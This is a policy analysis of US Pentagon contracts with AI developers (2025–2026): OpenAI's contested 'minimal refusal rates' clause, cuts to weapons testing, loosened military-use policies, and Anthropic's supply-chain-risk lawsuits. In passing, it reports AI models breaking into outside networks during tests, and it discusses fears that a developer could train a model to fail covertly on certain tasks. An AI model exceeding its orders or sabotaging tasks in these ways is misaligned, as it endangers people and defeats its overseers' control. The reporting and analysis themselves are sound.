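Some clauses in the 2025 agreements concern safety. All four companies agreed to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon could prepare. Google was also due to lead seminars on responsible AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and said that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence. Her objection is reasonable, but the clauses do show that the officials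 who drafted them wanted the companies to tell them about risks.

Amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined these models as ones designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over whether OpenAI had agreed to this.

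It is fairly certain that the Pentagon made the request, because OpenAI confirmed it while denying the rest. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted the request. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the refusal clause was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days later said that this version was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase does not appear in any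 "active" contract with OpenAI. The official account is plausible, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file. Publishing the final text would have settled the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had supplied it when The Intercept published its article.

The records do not show what OpenAI delivered. The version of the contract that OpenAI signed on February 27, which extended its services to classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. The clause may have been removed, or other wording may have the same effect. The government also redacted an entire section called "System Oversight", which might contain the strongest safeguards in the deal or very weak ones. Biddle found no such section in the Google and xAI records, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified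 networks, so this is little evidence that they lack one.

It is also unclear what "minimal" would have required. Khlaaf thought it probably meant few safeguards or none. A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals, such as a model declining to translate an intercepted message because it mentions explosives. The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT would not help to prioritise targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a consumer product but useless to air force planners. The contract sets no numerical threshold and does not describe the requests that the models should accept. Comparing how often the public and military models decline the same prompts, and why, would be more informative than the contract.

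### Fewer independent testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is the main check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and gives its own assessment to the defence secretary and Congress. A service that wants a new missile is therefore not the only judge of whether it works.

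In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members under one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its assessment of the risk to civilians, which makes it harder to be sure that AI-augmented systems will work as promised. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data out of proprietary systems to check them properly.

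The Pentagon still tests AI despite the cuts. The office supervises major programmes, and a chatbot subscription would rarely have counted as one. Other parts of the Pentagon evaluate language models before they go onto classified networks. The cuts most affect the testing of large weapons programmes that use AI. Congress requires operational tests before most of these enter full production, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. But with about half its staff gone, the office has to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The cuts came months before Hegseth told the rest of the Pentagon to field AI faster.

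### Refusals and reliability in combat

The military objects to refusals because they can leave troops without help in an emergency. A refusal might delay a bank's marketing staff by an afternoon, but an air defence crew may have less than a minute to respond to a missile, and a medic treating soldiers for nerve agent exposure needs an answer about nerve agents. To the crew, a refusal is an equipment failure, like a radar shutting down. Nobody in the unit can appeal to the developer, and an enemy who learned what triggers refusals might try to cause them.

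Commanders also already answer to the law. US forces must follow the law of armed conflict, military courts can try those who break it, and lawyers advise on targeting. Voters can remove the elected politicians who control the armed forces, but they don't elect the people who write a company's usage policy. Even Khlaaf, who does not usually side with the Pentagon on this subject, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

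This is a good argument against letting a company decide whether a particular lawful strike should go ahead, but a weaker one for having no limits beyond the law. Legal accountability mostly comes afterward and depends on someone finding out what happened, which is difficult when the model and the mission are both classified. When an American airstrike killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not say whether his company's tools had been involved. The government also initially decides what is lawful, and Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Finally, law changes slowly, and Congress wrote most surveillance statutes before a machine could read everything an agency had collected.

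Commanders want reliability at least as much as safety researchers do. Soldiers who rely on a model also face adversaries who are trying to deceive it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The crews supervising it had little time or reason to object when it engaged friendly aircraft.

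Frontier models can fail in less familiar ways. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer networks during tests. The consequences could be worse in military use. If a military agent attacked a network outside its orders, another state might treat it as an act of war, and officers would see it as disobedience, which armies take seriously. This is presumably why NSPM-11 calls for systems that are steerable and controllable, and why, according to the Associated Press, it directs the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the chain of command.

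The two arguments are compatible. A commander could reject a supplier's usage policy and still insist on months of testing, which would be the most natural position for an armed force that wants full control of its tools. The January strategy instead treats usage policies and slow testing as roughly the same kind of obstacle. Command authority is a reason to remove usage policies, but not to speed up testing. To justify faster testing, Hegseth relied on the claim that AI is a race in which delay is worse than error. This might be true of drones, where both sides in Ukraine have had to adapt within weeks, but it is much less convincing for a system that advises on nuclear forces or picks targets near a school.

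### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Most of the rules in this section are orders that a president or defence secretary can change alone. Congress could make some of them permanent through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending and sets rules for the Pentagon. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive a safeguard in that act, because it would be a statutory requirement. The safeguard would also narrow what counts as "any lawful use". Recent acts have mostly required reporting on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

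The Senate version of the 2027 bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which Greenberg Traurig compares to the Pentagon's own Project Agincourt. This difference from the House version is unresolved. The command would give drones and other autonomous systems a permanent organisation with its own staff and a claim on the budget, and it might gather expertise in testing them. It would not by itself restrict what the weapons may do, and over time it would probably push strongly for buying more of them.

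The bill has moved slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, but the full House passed it by only 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) attributes Democrats' opposition mainly to the war in Iran. The House also arranged to attach a contentious voting bill to it before sending it to the Senate. An attempt to open debate on the Senate's own version had already failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed.

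Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise instead. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill and the defence spending bill to be settled at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), which ties any AI provisions to a much larger argument about the budget. The talks were still going on in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the Democrats who take over the committees will start again. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from Pentagon officials and closer scrutiny of contracts with private companies. His committee could ask to see the unredacted OpenAI agreement. Until Congress legislates, Hegseth's strategy remains in force, and he or a successor can tighten or loosen it with another memorandum.

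## How have developers' own limits on military use changed since 2018?

The use limits that Hegseth objected to in 2026 were much looser than developers' original limits. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each relaxed or dropped a rule against military work. All of these changes came at least eleven months before the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, so that policy cannot explain them. The policy does help explain the 2026 agreements, in which most developers accepted the Pentagon's language and, if they negotiated at all, did so over exceptions.

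### Four policies, 2018 to 2025

Google set limits on military use in 2018 after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work after learning of it early that year, and several resigned. In June, Google decided not to renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, in which Google said it would not pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

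This pledge still allowed some military work. Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and in December 2022 the company won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract. The words "principal purpose" also left room for general-purpose products such as chatbots, since few people would say their principal purpose is to injure people.

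In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Its executives cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and argued that democracies should lead it. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It is much harder for a critic to show that oversight was not appropriate than it would have been to show, by pointing to a weapons contract, that Google had broken the old rule.

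Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The revised policy still prohibited using its services to "develop or use weapons" or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that the blanket ban had made it unclear whether work it approved of was allowed, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. This explanation is plausible because the old wording, read literally, would have kept an army hospital from using ChatGPT to schedule appointments, though OpenAI could have exempted such uses and kept the ban on warfare.

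Anthropic made exceptions for particular customers and later widened them. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy did not allow. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. By January 2026, however, its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations.

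Meta also kept its ban on military use but exempted some users. The licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not stop people who had already downloaded the model, so the ban had mostly kept out customers who obey licences, such as American defence contractors.

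All these reasons come from public statements by companies with a commercial interest, and none of them mentioned revenue. Military contracts were too small to matter much to Google or Meta, though both may have wanted good relations with Washington. Google could already have cited competition with China in 2018. The difference by 2024 was probably that general-purpose models had become good enough for intelligence analysts to want them, so a broad ban now meant turning away customers.

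### OpenAI's contract and its principles

On February 27, 2026, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. The next day, it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

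The contract wording was weaker than the red lines because both restrictions essentially committed the Pentagon to following existing rules. The contract let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so there may be few such cases. The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and listed laws that the Pentagon already had to obey.

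OpenAI replied that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own policy. This would be a gain, especially since Trump ordered an update of the directive in June, but the published text only partly supports the claim. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites the directive dated January 25, 2023, but the one about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. A court could take that to mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

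The deal angered some of OpenAI's employees and customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for it. On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers personal data bought from commercial brokers. A promise only to obey the law would have allowed US agencies to buy such data and analyse it with AI, which is lawful according to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

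The amendment still has gaps. The word "intentionally" probably exempts information about Americans that turns up in a search aimed at foreigners. A government lawyer might also argue that the clause adds nothing to existing law because it opens with "consistent with applicable laws". That reading seems strained, since it would leave the reference to purchased data with no purpose. The Pentagon also affirmed that the National Security Agency (NSA) and its other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but this assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published.

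OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would first have to detect the breach. OpenAI says it can do so because the models run only in the cloud, behind filters that it operates and updates, and because its own security-cleared staff take part. Cloud hosting alone does not guarantee that a developer can detect breaches. Claude Gov also reaches the Pentagon through cloud providers, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Detection depends on who runs the filters and reads the logs, but the government redacted the contract's section on system oversight.

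OpenAI's engineers may not be a reliable safeguard against misuse. Biddle found that the contract allows them to deploy to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, to help personnel use the system. An engineer there might well notice misuse, but secrecy rules could prevent them from fully reporting it to the company.

OpenAI also says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other technical safeguards around the model. If so, it could block a use without proving a breach, which would make this discretion more valuable than any of the published clauses. But it is hard to reconcile with "all lawful purposes", and the published text does not specify whether OpenAI's or the Pentagon's decision prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request.

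OpenAI's argument about autonomous weapons is less convincing. The company says these weapons would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. A drone that has lost radio contact may need one, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to weapons over a network.

In July, OpenAI set out a general policy in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company says that its new principles cover existing Pentagon work and that David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped facilitate the process. The principles rule out the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", which is close to the language of Directive 3000.09. They do not require people to approve each action if people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other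 constraints. OpenAI does not rule out offensive operations or targeting, though it promises closer scrutiny of targeting. Its usage policy thirty months earlier had forbidden "warfare" altogether.

OpenAI's July principles are looser than its February red lines, although the company describes the two as consistent. An OpenAI model directing a drone that hunts tanks for an hour inside an area marked out by an officer would cross the February line, read plainly, but could satisfy the July principles. The principles are also looser than Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested as late as November, when it reported that they bar the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

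On surveillance, OpenAI's principles go beyond existing law in places. For example, OpenAI will not support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them. But these are company policies, so OpenAI decides what violates them and can revise them. It also accepts that it may have a limited view of highly sensitive deployments, and says public institutions should oversee them. In August it announced an effort to help those institutions with training and tools (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). These would be useful to a congressional committee or an inspector general, but neither could do much without access to the classified systems, which OpenAI cannot grant.

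### Google and the eight-company agreements

Google signed its own classified agreement on April 27, 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026) that the company had amended its existing contract to include API access, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests to Google's models. The Pentagon may use the Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

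According to The Next Web, the main limit is that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, and experts told Nolan that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The condition about human supervision may apply to both uses. If it does, the clause does not advise against mass surveillance that is properly supervised.

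Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He also cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage". Google also cannot see what users ask on networks isolated from the internet. The Pentagon therefore decides for itself whether it is respecting the limit, and Google would probably learn of a violation only through a leak.

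Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, after having advanced in it. The official reason was a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google apparently still distinguishes between selling access to a general model and building a particular weapon, a year after deleting a pledge that made roughly the same distinction. But outsiders learned of the review only because somebody showed the records to a reporter, and Google's managers could change their minds without announcing it.

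On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and names no forbidden uses. It praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still settling details, so individual contracts may contain limits that the announcement omits, as OpenAI's presumably does. SpaceX's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use", and no separate prohibition in its terms seems to have become public.

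The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the suppliers' models included open-source ones, which he called a new effort for the department. If the Pentagon holds a model's weights, it can run and retrain the model without the developer. The developer could still forbid some uses in a licence, but it would have no filters in place and no way to detect a breach, as Meta found with Llama.

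### When another supplier is available

If the next-best model is nearly as good and switching to it is quick and inexpensive, the Pentagon will switch rather than accept a limit it dislikes. The developer that refused then loses the contract, and a rival supplies much the same capability on looser terms, so the use that the developer objected to may go ahead anyway. Every developer can foresee this, so each has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A joint refusal would solve the problem, but competitors who agree on what terms to offer a customer may be breaking antitrust law.

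A developer can demand less of the Pentagon when the Pentagon has more suppliers. Google's refusal to continue with Maven kept its engineers out of the project but did not stop it. Palantir took over the work, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In 2026 the Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within hours. Michael then said that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the May agreements were meant to secure "diversity of supply".

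The terms also got weaker as more suppliers signed. OpenAI won a separate ban on domestic surveillance in March and had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, but Google settled for advisory wording in April. Competition may have weakened Google's position, but Google may also have cared less about the wording than OpenAI, which was facing a public backlash.

One exception is a model that is clearly better than its rivals. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026 despite the administration's ban, presumably because no other model was as good at finding software vulnerabilities. Replacement can also be slow. According to Biddle, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had banned them. Axios reported that the Pentagon was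 still using them in late April. A supplier in this position has some leverage, but that leverage shrinks as the customer tests and installs a substitute. The Pentagon may also accept a limit that hardly hinders it, as it seems to have done when it agreed to keep OpenAI's services from the NSA.

A refusal can also affect what other suppliers ask for. After Anthropic made surveillance and autonomous weapons a public issue, OpenAI had to explain to its own staff and customers how it would handle both. Otherwise, OpenAI might not have sought the March amendment.

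The argument depends on enough companies being willing to replace one that refuses. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, studied this willingness. He invited 370 American companies whose AI products might have military uses to take a survey, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed 15 respondents, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. He concluded that commercial AI companies find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules, which he considered among the most significant obstacles. They preferred contracts that were quick, flexible and open to negotiation.

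The results are weak evidence about frontier developers. About 84 percent of the companies surveyed counted as small businesses, and Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before the military market for large language models existed. All participants were volunteers, and about 77 percent of the companies had already carried out a Pentagon contract. Companies that avoid military work on principle had less reason to answer. Bowne also worked for the Pentagon and told participants so, which may have made some of them more polite. He acknowledged most of these problems and warned against generalising from the sample.

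Even so, the study makes it more plausible that the Pentagon can usually find another willing supplier. It also suggests a drawback to the "any lawful use" policy that Hegseth may not have considered. Bowne recommended "other transaction" agreements, the type that OpenAI signed in 2025, partly because companies can negotiate their terms. A mandatory clause on permitted uses means companies can't negotiate one of those terms.

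### Employees and scientists

The Maven protest worked because Google had little to lose by giving in. The contract was worth a few million dollars, the company was competing hard for engineers, and few of its rivals were publicly defending military AI.

The protest of April 2026 was much smaller than the one in 2018. More than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and the total later reached about a thousand. That was roughly half a percent of the approximately 190,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, whereas nearly 5 percent of its workforce had signed the 2018 petition. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff that it was proud to work with the military.

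A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had signed similar deals, and that refusing might be expensive, as it had been for Anthropic. A DeepMind researcher said some employees did not know about the agreement because the company had not announced it internally.

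Employees had more influence at OpenAI, which had already weighed their likely reaction before accepting "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil. Staff objected to the February deal and customers boycotted the company, and the surveillance amendment followed within days. It is impossible to say how much staff influenced the amendment, but the episode suggests that protest can change a contract's wording without stopping the deal.

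In March 2026, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. They argued that punishing a developer for its safeguards would discourage open debate about the risks of AI, and that contractual and technical limits matter more until Congress legislates. They also told the court that concern about these uses extended well beyond one company. But the brief put no pressure on their own employers, and both companies kept or signed classified agreements afterwards.

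The largest refusal by scientists in recent American history had a similarly limited effect. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments. The programme went ahead because government laboratories and defence contractors did most of the work and many other academics applied for the grants. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, and opponents cited the pledge, but doubts about the technology and pressure on the budget would probably have led to cuts anyway.

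Frontier AI researchers are scarcer than physicists were, and far fewer organisations employ them, so a mass refusal could do more damage. But a physicist could turn down a missile defence grant and carry on with other research. A DeepMind researcher who objects to the classified use of Gemini has no separate military project to turn down, because the Pentagon mostly buys a model built for everyone. To withhold their labour, that researcher would have to stop improving Gemini, which in practice means resigning.

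## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when it publicly refused to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September 2026 it had won in one court and lost in another.

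The lawsuits made public much of what the two sides had written and said to each other. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government disputed few of the facts in the judgment but disagreed strongly about what they meant.

### Three months of negotiation

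In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first drop all its usage restrictions for the Pentagon, contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had always been part of its policy for Pentagon users, so the Pentagon had worked under them since it began using Claude. In that time it had given Anthropic a security clearance and a contract.

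From December 2025 to early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei wrote in January that his proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

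Both sides were less restrained in public. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms from every AI supplier in his January strategy, and he said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject again in a *New York Times* interview.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not,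 he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That Korean War-era law lets the president require companies to fill defence orders.

Lin thought that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are easier to reconcile than she allowed, because an armed force has most to fear from a supplier it can't easily replace. Still, it would be strange to force a company to supply software that you believe it might secretly sabotage, and both threats were obviously meant to get Anthropic to drop its two limits.

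On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

### The orders and the designations

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post. He also barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

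Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was the greatest danger to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also have Pentagon contracts, so if they had taken the ban literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The ban was also the hardest part of Hegseth's response to defend. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, but he did not withdraw it.

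Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for federal users, and the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin found no record that any agency had raised a supply chain concern about the company before that day.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic was a risk. Michael finished the memo on Monday, March 2, while he was still negotiating with the company. Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said a reorganisation had made his office responsible for those about AI. Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer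 ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged most of these actions in San Francisco. It challenged the designation under the second statute in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires challenges under that law to go directly there. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the documents at issue, a determination dated March 3, until March 19.

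### The government's case

The government argued mainly that elected leaders should decide which lawful operations go ahead, and that no supplier should be able to veto them.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Lin treated this as an offer to make the limits more flexible, while Michael treated it as a demand for a role in approving operations. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic could have granted an exception, refused it, or answered too late.

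Some people with no stake in the dispute share the underlying worry. An article in Tech Policy Press calls Anthropic's position "reverse regulation", in which private companies decide how public institutions may use an important technology. According to the article, use restrictions are legal and common, but companies should not use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. This objection applies even if Anthropic's limits are good, because the next company to impose its views on the armed forces might have much worse ones.

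The government also argued that it could not trust the model. Nobody can tell everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, and tests cover only some situations. A supplier that disapproved of the Pentagon's work could train its next model to fail at certain tasks, and perhaps nobody would notice until the failure mattered. Government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the government worried that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation.

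This argument has a real basis, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon didn't trust it, which Michael's memo attributed partly to the company's conduct in the press. Open disagreement is weak evidence of planned sabotage, since a saboteur would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Michael had also warned about Anthropic shutting off Claude during an operation, but he dropped the warning a week later, which did not help the government's case.

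### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be terrible. Harris and Cho quote its statement that using current models this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon had good reason to listen, since a developer knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not, but it did not necessarily have reason to accept a ban. The Pentagon's own rules require it to test autonomous weapons before fielding them, and good tests should reveal whether a model is unreliable. If they did, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's limit, but the limit would also have been less necessary.

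The company's objection to surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would not remove it. Amodei told Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic added that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The government can fairly reply that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company's view of privacy should not replace a vote. But Congress had not done so, and Anthropic was only declining to take part in the meantime.

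Anthropic's best argument was that the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Anthropic could make this argument while accepting nearly everything the government claimed about military authority. The Pentagon can insist on its own terms and reject any supplier that refuses them, but that does not give it a reason to stop the supplier from selling to others.

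The government replied that cancelling its own contract would leave Claude inside products it buys from other companies. That concern is sensible and could justify telling contractors not to use Claude in Pentagon work, but not the ban on all commercial activity. Lin rejected the argument because Michael's memo had never mentioned it and ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors.

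### Two statutes and two rulings

The two designations had much the same practical aim but relied on different laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
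| What is at risk | national security systems | covered information technology products |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | unlawful (August 27) | upheld, 2–1 (September 25) |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, because Congress had written that definition for covert attacks by hostile parties and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, which the statute required him to do. His letters to six congressional committees were identical and did not discuss any such measures.

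More importantly, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Her evidence included the insults in the two social media posts and the memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government said it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because of the government's own theory of the risk. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed that fear.

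Lin blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's designation, and Hegseth's wider ban, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was much more favourable to the government. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The same three judges heard the full case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

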